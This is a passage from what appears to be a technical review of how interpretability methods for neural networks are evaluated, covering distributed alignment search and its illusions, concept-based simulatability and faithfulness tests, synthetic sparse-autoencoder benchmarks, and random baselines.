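Arad, Belinkov and colleagues warn that such a flexible method might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the transformation can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any neural network can be matched to any algorithm. A perfect score would then mean nothing. Restricting the search to linear subspaces avoids this problem but may miss variables that are represented non-linearly.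 *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained language model. The restriction may therefore miss little, although researchers who search only for linear representations will rarely find non-linear ones.

*PLOT* (2026) speeds up the search by first narrowing down where a variable could be, then running DAS only there. In one comparison, it matched the full search's 99.1% accuracy in less than a third of the time.

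### Subspaces the model does not normally use

A search that rewards any change in the answer may find a subspace that works for the wrong reason. In the two-number example, suppose later layers read only the second entry of the activation, which is 2 for both cities. Copying Tokyo's whole activation into Paris then has no effect on the answer. But swapping along $(0.6,0.8)$ raises the second entry to 4.4 and can change the answer, because this direction mixes the two entries and so carries the cities' difference in the first entry into the second.

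*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, calls this an interpretability illusion. In the paper's toy network, only one unit carries information from the input to the output. Swapping along a combination of two other units, one that doesn't affect the output and one that the input doesn't affect, has exactly the same effect as swapping that unit. To check for the illusion, the paper proposes removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers and repeating the swap. In the two-city example, this leaves $(0,1)$. The cities don't differ along that direction, so the effect disappears.

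In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond that this definition is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions. They attribute the practical examples of illusions to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give much more evidence on how often something like this happens. They compare the effect of swapping along a learned direction with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place. Copying the whole activation involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the two-city example, swapping along $(0.6,0.8)$ raises the second entry by 2.4 and swapping along the perpendicular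 direction lowers it by 2.4, so the total change is zero. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole when the rest pushes the other way.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to find single directions at 18,221 places in six small language models. At 16,489 of them, the learned direction changed the output significantly more than copying the whole activation did. At 4,300 places, the direction had an effect, usually small, even though copying the whole activation had no significant effect, even in combination with another part of the text. The excess came largely from training DAS to make the expected answer as likely as possible. When they trained it to match the effect of copying the whole activation instead, the learned directions' effects fell close to that level.

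Held-out data do not solve this problem, because a direction that exaggerates the difference between Paris and Tokyo will do the same for cities that were not in its training data. Copying the whole activation just before the output has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire text. On RAVEL's test prompts, DAS exceeded that effect in 223 of the 224 cases where a single direction could measurably exceed it.

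RAVEL and MIB are partly protected because they score answers as right or wrong, so a larger push doesn't raise the score once the answer has changed, though it can still turn failures into successes. At 8,800 of the 16,489 places, DAS was also significantly more accurate than the whole copy. RAVEL's isolation questions add some protection, since an intervention that works through an accidental pathway must leave other attributes unchanged to score well. MIB's published averages for cities combine isolation questions with questions that test whether the attribute changes, so they do not show whether DAS changes the country more often than the whole copy does.

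An excess does not prove that a direction is wrong, either. Makelov and colleagues checked one direction for the task with Mary and John and judged it highly faithful to the model's computation, yet its effect was inflated. By the figures Tanyel and Ayvaz cite, swapping along it reduced the model's preference for the original name by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for swapping the whole activation.

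DAS may therefore outperform latents partly because it can find directions that the model does not normally use. Neurons' lead over latents is harder to explain this way, because the masks can only select from fixed units.

### Choosing the variable in advance

These tests also require someone to guess what the model computes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where", since researchers propose an algorithm and then look for its variables in the activations. If the search fails, as it largely did for the carry, the guess may be wrong or the method may be too weak. Dictionaries can work without such a guess, but neither MIB nor the classification tasks count this in their scores.

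A perfect match can also mislead. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports one for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal", but the subspace turned out to break down into representations of the individual words. The paper also reports a variable for whether two things are equal that did not break down in this way, so researchers using DAS can tell the two cases apart if they look inside the subspace.

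Many of RAVEL's attributes require only a modest guess about what the model represents. The model can state a city's country and language, so it must have that information in some form, and the open question is whether the two can be separated. For hidden steps such as the carry in addition, researchers can compare algorithms that predict different answers after a swap, but only algorithms they have thought of.

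*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) introduces a newer method that requires researchers to specify only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. For the position variable, the list contains the four letters in the order the question gives them, and the rule is that the base question should take on the position the model favours in the source question. The expected answers come from the model's own probabilities, so the method needs neither correct answers nor hand-matched pairs of texts. It performed about as well as DAS on MIB with the same amount of data and training.

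This also lets researchers study mistakes, which MIB excludes by dropping every example the model gets wrong. On science questions, the new method's subspace tracked the model's own answers, including wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers. Someone still has to suggest position as a variable to look for, and for the carry, they must also work out the two possible sums.

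## Predicting a model's outputs from its concepts

RAVEL and MIB test one proposed variable at a time. Another kind of test starts with a whole explanation of a classifier, which is a set of named concepts with weights for how much each counts towards each answer. A good explanation should let someone predict the classifier's answers on new inputs, including its mistakes. Researchers call this property simulatability. Testing it requires neither a guess about the classifier's variables nor the concept labels needed to match features to images.

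### A language model as the reader

Studies with human readers are slow and expensive. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, use a language model as the reader instead. Their main experiments covered more than 24,000 settings and cost about seven dollars. The classifiers sort biographies into ten professions, film reviews from two websites into positive and negative, and tweets into four emotions. A run has five steps:

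1. Extract concepts from the classifier's activations on its training texts, in the second-to-last layer.
2. Name each concept with the five common words that activate it most strongly.
3. Compute how much each concept counts towards each class.
4. Give the reader, GPT-4o mini, the task, the names and the weights. Some versions add 20 example texts with the classifier's answers.
5. Ask for the answers to 20 new texts.

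For step 3, let $u_i$ be the strength of concept $i$ in a text and $y_c$ the classifier's score for class $c$. The concept's contribution is

$$u_i\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial u_i}.$$

If a "surgery" concept has strength 3 and each unit adds 0.5 to the score for "surgeon", the concept contributes 1.5 to that score. A concept's weight for a class is its average contribution over the texts that the classifier assigns to that class. The prompt shows weights as plus and minus signs because language models compare numbers poorly.

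The reader's score is the share of new texts on which it gives the same answer as the classifier. The explanation's value is the difference between the reader's scores with and without it. In step 5 the reader never sees which concepts are active in the new texts, since an entry such as "surgery: ++" would reveal the classifier's answer.

| Explanation | Rank | Average gain, in percentage points |
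|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 1 | 7.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 (tied) | 3.9 |
| Independent component analysis | 2 (tied) | 3.5 |
| Plain neurons | 4 | 2.1 |
| No explanation | 5 | 0 |
| Principal component analysis | 6 | −1.8 |
| Singular value decomposition | 7 | −2.8 |

Independent component analysis looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, and singular value decomposition is closely related to principal component analysis. Poché and colleagues used separate texts to choose the number of concepts for each method, from 3 to 500.

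Non-negative matrix factorisation came first, but its lead is smaller than it looks. It only works on activations without negative values, so the researchers ran it on just two of the five classifiers, which they had modified for the purpose. In direct comparisons, it beat the autoencoder by 2.6 points and plain neurons by only 1.0. The autoencoder beat neurons by 1.8 points, and this gap varied between runs with a standard deviation of 12. The autoencoder was an early design, so a current one might do better. With two Gemini models as readers, non-negative matrix factorisation stayed first, while the autoencoder and the neurons swapped second and third.

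The concepts' names also affect the score. The researchers tried choosing each name from a list of labels proposed by OpenAI's o1 model, which did worse than using the five words, although the concepts were the same.

### Readers that solve the task themselves

GPT-4o mini can tell a nurse from a surgeon without knowing anything about the classifier, so it could predict the classifier's outputs without using the concepts. ConSim limits this in two ways. Half of the selected texts are ones that the classifier got wrong, so a reader that always gives the true label scores only about 50%. In some runs, the classes also have meaningless names such as "Class_0". The table shows the average gains for the three best extraction methods.

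| Prompt with the explanation | Prompt without it | Gain, real class names | Gain, anonymous classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | Task description only | 1.7 | 15.0 |
| Concepts and examples | Examples | −0.3 | 5.8 |
| Concepts, and examples with their active concepts | Examples | −0.5 | 4.4 |

With real class names, the explanations made almost no difference, so nearly all of the benefit in ConSim's ranking comes from the runs with anonymous classes.

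Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, broadly reproduced the ranking with newer readers and then examined both kinds of run. With real class names, a reader that saw only the task description matched the classifier on more than 70% of texts in several datasets. Since the classifier was wrong on half of the texts, the reader must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes to reach 70%. Some of those texts are presumably ambiguous or mislabelled, so any competent reader would give the same "wrong" answer. Including the classifier's mistakes therefore removes less of the reader's advantage than their 50% share of the texts suggests.

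The quality of the concepts hardly mattered in such runs. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, the autoencoder's main concept for "dentist" had the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified". Singular value decomposition produced only a concept that counted against "dentist", with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", yet both explanations scored 0.712. Gains were clearest on tasks the reader could not easily solve alone, such as telling apart similar emotions like anger and annoyance. Telling the reader to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores.

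Anonymous classes introduce a different shortcut. When the prompt contains no examples, the reader can only learn what "Class_0" means from the explanation, so much of the 15-point gain could come from working out the labels. To test this, Poché and colleagues wrote a sham explanation with one concept per class, named after the class. With anonymous classes, it beat every real method, even though it only links "Class_0" to "surgeon" and reveals nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

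ConSim's ranking may therefore partly reflect how clearly each method's concepts match the classes. Autoencoders and non-negative matrix factorisation often produce a concept that fits one profession, while principal components tend to mix several. Poché and colleagues recommend reporting the sham explanation's score alongside the others, and using harder tasks and more of the classifier's mistakes. They also recommend using several readers, since one of their four, Llama-3.1-8B, did not show the other three's small gains.

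### Replacing the reader with a sum

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, avoid these shortcuts by having no reader at all. They ask whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's own computation. Their measure, SURF, predicts the outputs of an image classifier from the concepts with a simple sum, called a surrogate. If $p_{c,k}$ is the strength of concept $k$ for class $c$ in an image, and $\alpha_{c,k}$ is its weight, the predicted score for the class is

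$$\hat y_c=\sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\,p_{c,k}.$$

SURF then measures two errors on test images. One is the average gap between the predicted and actual scores. The other compares the probabilities $\hat q_c$ and $q_c$ that result from these scores:

$$\text{probability error}=\tfrac12\sum_c|q_c-\hat q_c|.$$

For example, if the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the error is 0.2. The maximum possible error is 1.

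Researchers had often measured faithfulness by deleting the most important concepts and seeing how much the classifier's performance fell. Kumar and Ahuja object that there is no agreed way to delete a concept. In an earlier version of their paper (2025), they removed 12 concepts one by one from a photograph of a face. When they set the affected activations to zero, the probability of "face" fell quickly, which suggested that the explanation was faithful. When they used average values instead, the probability fell more slowly, which suggested that it was not. Deletion can also create activations unlike those real images produce, and an automatic detector flagged many such cases for two of the three extraction methods they tried.

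They also reject two earlier surrogates. One rebuilds the activation from the concepts and passes it through the classifier's last layer, so it ignores the weights that users see. The other rebuilds the activation with a trained neural network of about a million parameters. A user could not do that calculation mentally, and the network may compensate for a poor explanation.

To compare the measures, Kumar and Ahuja started with an explanation that is perfect by construction. In the last layer, the score for class $c$ is the product of the activation and a weight vector $\mathbf{w}_c$, plus a constant. The direction of $\mathbf{w}_c$ can therefore serve as the only concept for that class, with the vector's length as its weight. They then randomised the weights, and later the directions too. SURF's probability error was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random weights and 0.883 with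 both random. The rebuilding surrogate did not detect the random weights at all. One version of the trained network matched the classifier's top answer on 9% of images with the perfect explanation and on 98% with weights and directions both random.

SURF was bound to pass the first part of this test because its formula has the same form as the layer it explains. With random weights, the surrogate still picked the classifier's top class for 97.5% of images, but the score for the true class was off by 83% on average. The random weights, all between 0 and 1, were evidently much too small. Small scores make the probabilities nearly equal without necessarily changing which is highest. A large probability error can therefore mean that an explanation has the wrong overall scale, which is less serious than having the wrong concepts.

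### Faithfulness on familiar and unfamiliar images

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on a classifier for the 101 object categories in the Caltech-101 dataset. They fitted the concepts on training images and scored them on other images.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Same top class as the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2% |
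| ConceptSHAP | training to preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | non-negative matrix factorisation | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | non-negative matrix factorisation | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | a subspace for each concept | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | subspaces found from image segments | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 505 latents, five active at once | 0.195 | 99.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The autoencoder did best by a wide margin and gave a compact explanation. Most other methods fit five concepts for each class, so predicting all 101 scores takes 505 concept values per image. Each class's concepts come only from images of that class, which may be why they predict the scores of other classes badly.

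The autoencoder's lead depends on the measure and the classifier. Kumar and Ahuja repeated the test on two other image classifiers, VGG11 and InceptionV3. The autoencoder again had the lowest probability errors, 0.567 on VGG11 and 0.226 on InceptionV3, but it matched the top class on only 62% and 72% of images. ICE matched it on 94% of images for VGG11, and MCD on 89% for InceptionV3. When the task was predicting facial attributes, MCD matched 97% of the classifier's answers, compared with 82% for the autoencoder.

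Unfamiliar images are a harder test. In the 2025 version of the paper, Kumar and Ahuja fitted concepts on Caltech-101 and tested them on handwritten characters and photographs of textures. None of the classifier's 101 categories is correct for these images, but it still divides its probability among them, and a faithful explanation should predict how. The existing methods had probability errors above 0.14, even after the researchers had tuned them to match the classifier's scores. A method that learned its concepts directly from those scores made predictions close to the classifier's. The test did not include a sparse autoencoder, so it is unknown how well latents would predict the classifier's outputs on these images.

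That method's success also shows the limits of faithfulness as a goal. On one classifier it had no error, because it had recovered the last layer's weight vectors. That explanation has one concept per class, and the obvious name for each concept is the class name. The sham explanation that won under ConSim has the same structure. Kumar and Ahuja therefore say that researchers should report SURF together with an analysis of interpretability.

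Both tests also cover only the end of the network. SURF's sum makes sense there because the scores depend linearly on the last activations. Most latents in the language-model benchmarks come from earlier layers, where the scores do not depend linearly on the activations.

### A wrong name that predicts well

One prompt in the ConSim paper includes a concept with the words "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". The concept counts towards "dentist", presumably because many dentists in the data worked in India. A researcher who saw this might name the concept "dental clinics".

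Let $A$ be 1 if a biography contains dental terms, let $B$ be 1 if it contains Indian names or places, and let each be 0 otherwise. A simplified classifier outputs "dentist" if $2A+2B-1$ is positive and "surgeon" if not. The reader believes that $B$ stands for dental clinics.

| Biographies | Number | $2A+2B-1$ | Classifier | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentists in India | 30 | 3 | dentist | dentist |
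| Dentists elsewhere | 20 | 1 | dentist | dentist |
| Surgeons elsewhere | 45 | −1 | surgeon | surgeon |
| Surgeons in India | 5 | 1 | dentist | surgeon |

The reader is right about 95 of the 100 biographies, even though one of the two names is wrong. If the classifier had got half of the test texts wrong, as in ConSim, the score would fall to 50% and reveal the problem. SURF would find no error with either set of texts, because it uses the values of $A$ and $B$ but not their names.

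### Good names that predict badly

Suppose a classifier labels biographies as "nurse" or "surgeon". Let $N$ be 1 if a biography contains nursing terms, $S$ be 1 if it contains surgical terms and $F$ be 1 if it uses "she". The classifier answers "nurse" if $2N-2S+3F$ is positive. The explanation lists $N$ and $S$ with the right names and weights but leaves out $F$.

| Biographies | Number | Full score | Classifier | Score without $F$ | Prediction |
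|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He", surgical terms | 20 | −2 | surgeon | −2 | surgeon |
| "She", surgical terms | 50 | 1 | nurse | −2 | surgeon |
| "He", nursing terms | 10 | 2 | nurse | 2 | nurse |
| "She", nursing terms | 20 | 5 | nurse | 2 | nurse |

The explanation predicts only half of the answers, even though $N$ and $S$ would each have a perfect F1 against human labels and the classifier uses both. The low score is fair because the explanation does not reveal the classifier's main fault, but the score does not show that either feature is meaningless.

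A high score on new inputs is thus evidence that the concepts and weights together are enough to predict the classifier's outputs. In ConSim, it is also evidence that the concepts' names are good enough for this. A high score does not show that each concept is needed or correctly named.

The score a concept gets from removing it and measuring the loss depends heavily on the test texts. In the dentist example, $A$ and $B$ have equal weights, but leaving $A$ out of the sum changes the prediction for the 20 dentists outside India, while leaving out $B$ changes it only for the five surgeons in India. If the test included more surgeons in India, $B$ would look more important, even though the classifier would be the same.

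Changing a single concept in the input gives a more direct test. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates pairs of texts, such as CVs, that differ in one concept and whatever depends on it. It then compares the effect of that change on the model with the effect that an explanation assigns to the concept. The explanations tested had substantial room for improvement.

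## Tests with known features and with random ones

An accuracy of 0.72 on a probing task is hard to judge without knowing what a perfect dictionary and a useless one would score. Researchers test how close dictionaries come to the right answer by using games and artificial data whose features they know in advance. They also replace the dictionary or the model with a random one to see how much of a score comes from learning.

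### Board games

Games were an early source of known features to test against. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small GPT-style model trained to predict moves in Othello, a game played with black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the rules or the board, and the game has far too many possible continuations to memorise. A probe could still read the state of the board from the model's activations. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven other language models also learned the board layout, so the result does not depend on one architecture.

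In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used such models to test sparse autoencoders. They studied an Othello model and a chess model. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. At any point in a game, a program can determine whether a particular piece is on a particular square, such as a knight on f3. With 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, this gives 768 concepts with exact labels, and researchers can check whether any latent fires exactly when one of them is true.

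The labels are exact, but they are still human concepts. A probe can show that the board is readable from the activations, but not that the model stores it square by square. Games also violate the assumption that only a few features are active at once. On a full Othello board, 64 statements about disc colour are true at once. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that in the late layers of an Othello model, the number of active latents came close to the activation's 128 dimensions. A dictionary design that does badly on Othello might therefore do better on text.

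### A reference dictionary for one kind of sentence

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) gives an approximate answer key for the Mary and John task that MIB later included, in which GPT-2 small has to supply the name that occurs only once. It describes each prompt by three attributes: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of them comes first. The feature for a value, such as "the repeated name is John", is the average activation over prompts with that value minus the average over all prompts. To change the repeated name from John to Peter, one subtracts John's feature from the activation and adds Peter's.

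This supervised dictionary needs only three features per activation to reconstruct what the model uses for the task. In more than 80% of cases, swapping one feature led to the same answer as substituting the activations from a prompt with the new value. This shows that a short and effective description exists, though its features may not be the model's true units.

The sparse autoencoders did not find an equally good set of features. With those trained only on prompts for this task, editing features could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that occurs once, but it required changing more features. Autoencoders trained on general text often required changes to 32 features or more. For attributes with two values, the task-specific autoencoders tended to learn many more than two latents that had no clear interpretation.

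The autoencoders also missed features that the model uses. In one attention head, removing the repeated name had about the same effect on the output as removing the name that occurs once, yet the autoencoders found latents for many of the names that occur once and few of the repeated ones. The features of the names that occur once were slightly larger, and when the researchers shrank those features, more latents for the repeated names appeared. The lack of a latent for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use that concept.

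### SynthSAEBench

To get a complete answer key, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from their own list of features:

1. Draw 16,384 random directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions, then adjust them to reduce their overlap.
2. Give each feature a frequency, from 40% of activations for the most common to 0.05% for the rarest.
3. For each activation, draw the features that fire, with some tending to fire together.
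4. Enforce a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 form 128 family trees, in which a child can fire only if its parent does and siblings never fire together.
5. Draw a strength for each firing feature, usually around 4 or 5, and make a child stronger when its parent is stronger.
6. Multiply each direction by its strength, add them up and add a fixed offset.

The trees imitate chains such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". An average activation contains 34 active features. The typical direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be this crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

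Two scores measure how well an autoencoder recovers the list. Matched cosine similarity pairs each of its $L$ decoder directions $\mathbf{w}_j$ with a different true direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, choosing the pairs that give the highest total, and takes the average:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{pairs }(i,j)}|\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_i|$$

A random dictionary would score about 0.15 instead of zero, because each of its directions has 16,384 chances of a near match. A "bridge" latent tilted 17 degrees towards "Golden Gate" would score 0.96 for its pair.

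Firing F1 is the average F1 score when each latent is used as a detector for the true feature nearest to it. It can reveal errors that comparing directions would miss. For example, a latent for words beginning with S could point in exactly the right direction and still have lower recall because it doesn't fire on "short".

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five autoencoder designs with 4,096 latents each. The best, a Matryoshka autoencoder, reached a firing F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes should do better because they had labels and a tuned threshold for each feature, but their score shows that the inputs contained enough information to detect these features more accurately than the autoencoders did. Letting more latents fire raised recall and lowered precision.

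Reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of how well an autoencoder recovered the true features. Matryoshka autoencoders came closest to the true features despite reconstructing the activations relatively badly. Matching Pursuit autoencoders pick latents one at a time, always taking the one that best fits what is left of the activation. When the researchers represented the features in fewer dimensions, these autoencoders reconstructed the activations better but matched the true features less well, apparently because they exploited accidental overlaps between directions.

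No sparse autoencoder design recovers all the features in SynthSAEBench, even though every feature there is a single direction. This weakens a common defence of sparse autoencoders, that they fail on language models because some features there are not single directions. Sparse autoencoders can fail without such features, though these may still contribute to the failures in real models.

Training also favors hedging when a dictionary has only a quarter as many latents as there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because dictionaries for language models are probably also too small to give every feature its own latent. They see recovering features under these conditions as the problem designers need to solve.

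### How artificial data differ from a model's

SynthSAEBench has no circular features like the ring of weekdays in a real model. Its trees and correlations are rough approximations. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how crowded they are, so the benchmark's settings for these are guesses. Real models may also have structure that nobody has thought to include. The data contain no text, so they can't be used to test labels or steering. Chanin later used them to check other autoencoder benchmarks.

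The choice of settings can greatly change the result. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) put 3,200 random directions into only 100 dimensions, where a typical direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, even though all four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations.

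A recovery rate of 8% is less surprising given how often the features fire. Their frequencies ranged from about one activation in 316,000 to one in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent 8% make up about 55% of all firings. The autoencoders found these features. A dictionary can therefore miss most features and still describe much of a typical activation. But it would be of little use for rare concepts, which may be the ones a safety researcher cares about.

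But frequency does not fully explain which features are recovered. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, another design, recovered three of 3,200. TopK also did best when Korznikov and colleagues ran SynthSAEBench. This advantage did not carry over to a real language model, where partly random versions of the TopK dictionary remained competitive with the trained one.

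### Three things to randomise

For real models, researchers can at least find out which scores do not depend on learning. They do this by changing one part of the process and keeping the rest:

| Control | What changes | What stays the same | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary | the dictionary's encoder or directions | the model and the texts | the value of training the dictionary |
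| Random model | the model's weights | the texts and the training method | the value of training the model |
| Another seed | the dictionary's random starting point | the model, the texts and the training method | how far the latents depend on chance |

### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary dictionaries of 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and three kinds with random parts:

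- In the **frozen decoder**, every latent keeps its random direction. Training adjusts only the encoder, which determines when the latent fires.
- In the **frozen encoder**, the weights that determine what a latent responds to stay random. Training adjusts the firing threshold and the directions.
- In the **soft-frozen decoder**, training can move a direction, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or higher.

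The table gives their results for BatchTopK with about 160 active latents per token, averaged over three training runs. Probing scores are accuracies on classification tasks, and causal editing is a version of the RAVEL test.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
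| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

They also measured automatic labelling, much as Wang and colleagues did. GPT-4o mini's descriptions predicted whether a latent would fire on other texts with 0.90 accuracy for the trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, citing scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for labelling, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline comes close to the trained autoencoders on every test.

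The gaps also look larger when measured from the right baseline. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.554 is much closer to having no effect than to the trained dictionary's 0.720. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, the trained dictionaries themselves scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so a random one could hardly do worse. With five latents, the best frozen dictionary in the table misclassified 20% of examples and the trained one 15%.

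The main criticism does hold for probing on a single latent, though, where the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained dictionary's improvement over guessing. Across all the models, layers and designs compared, the trained dictionary had a statistically significant advantage in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, but in only 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

### How random are the baselines?

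Labelling and probing depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The frozen-decoder and soft-frozen-decoder baselines both train the encoder, so neither randomises the part that these tests measure most directly. The frozen-encoder baseline does, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its latents having a labelling score above 0.7, while the trained dictionary averaged 0.90. Automatic labelling scores can therefore separate learned firing patterns from random ones, even if they cannot show whether the directions are right.

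The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. If a latent starts at direction $\mathbf{r}$, training can move it to

$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction of length 1 perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the direction of a concept, the latent now has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. The best of 73,728 purely random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of matching a given concept exactly, which is true, but a partial match may be enough for these tests.

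A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the possible similarity from 0.6 to about 0.31, but the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and the single-latent probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. So good directions for individual latents contribute little to either score.

### Why a large random dictionary can score well

A random direction overlaps a little with the direction of every concept, and in a large dictionary, some random directions overlap quite a lot with a given concept. A random direction can therefore keep much of its score on new texts, unlike a useless latent that scored well by luck.

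Suppose that texts with and without a concept differ by three standard deviations along the concept's direction, and that activations vary equally in $n$ dimensions. A latent whose direction has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the concept then has an AUROC of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{3c}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The concept's own direction, with $c=1$, scores 0.98. If $n$ is 2,304, the best of 73,728 random directions has a similarity of about 0.09 and scores only 0.57. If nearly all the variation lies in 100 dimensions, the best one has a similarity of about 0.40 and scores 0.80.

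Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so they are more like the second case than their number of dimensions suggests. Korznikov and colleagues used this by drawing their frozen decoder's random directions mainly from those in which Gemma's activations vary. This raised the variance explained from 0.430 to 0.570 and the single-latent probing score from 0.669 to 0.692.

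Having many features also helps with reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns to pick a few suitable directions from a very large random set, although they have not confirmed this. A test can counter the effect by limiting how many features a user may change. Makelov and colleagues set such a limit in their experiment with names. Autoencoders with frozen random directions did much worse than ordinary ones trained on the same task, but about as well as autoencoders trained on general text, the kind researchers normally use.

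One defence of sparse autoencoders is that groups of latents may represent concepts even if single latents do not. The probing results offer some support for this, since training helped more with five latents than with one. Korznikov and colleagues object that researchers label and steer latents one at a time, so a dictionary whose latents worked only in groups would not justify those uses. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders, and recommend reporting the three baselines alongside every new design.

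### Dictionaries for random models

A dictionary can also look good when the model it was trained on has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In one copy they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another they kept the trained embeddings, the input vectors for each token. A language model then labelled 100 latents from each dictionary and judged whether highlighted tokens in other texts fitted the labels.

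For the largest model, the labelling scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The researchers also replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different input each time. Labelling scores then fell nearly to chance.

That result suggests why random models do well. A random network still processes its inputs consistently, so it preserves the identity of a token through its layers. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sparse sum of new directions with the same strengths. An autoencoder can then find a latent that fires on the word "bridge". The label "the word 'bridge'" scores high because it describes the latent accurately, but the latent is not evidence of anything the model has learned.

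Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts, whereas in random models latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. A benchmark can therefore reduce the problem by choosing concepts that can't be identified from a single word.

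Labelling scores did separate trained from random models when the models were small, as Bricken and colleagues had found for a one-layer model. Karvonen and colleagues also extracted much more of the structure of chess games from a trained model than from a random one. Representing whether there is a knight on f3 requires tracking the earlier moves, which a random network has not learned to do. Heap and colleagues offer another explanation, that meaningful concepts tend to be rare in language but need not be in chess. They allow that dictionaries for trained models may capture more than those for random ones, and claim only that average labelling scores fail to show it.

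### Training the same dictionary twice

If a dictionary listed the units a model really uses, retraining it from a different random starting point should produce the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by changing only the seed, which sets the random starting values. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

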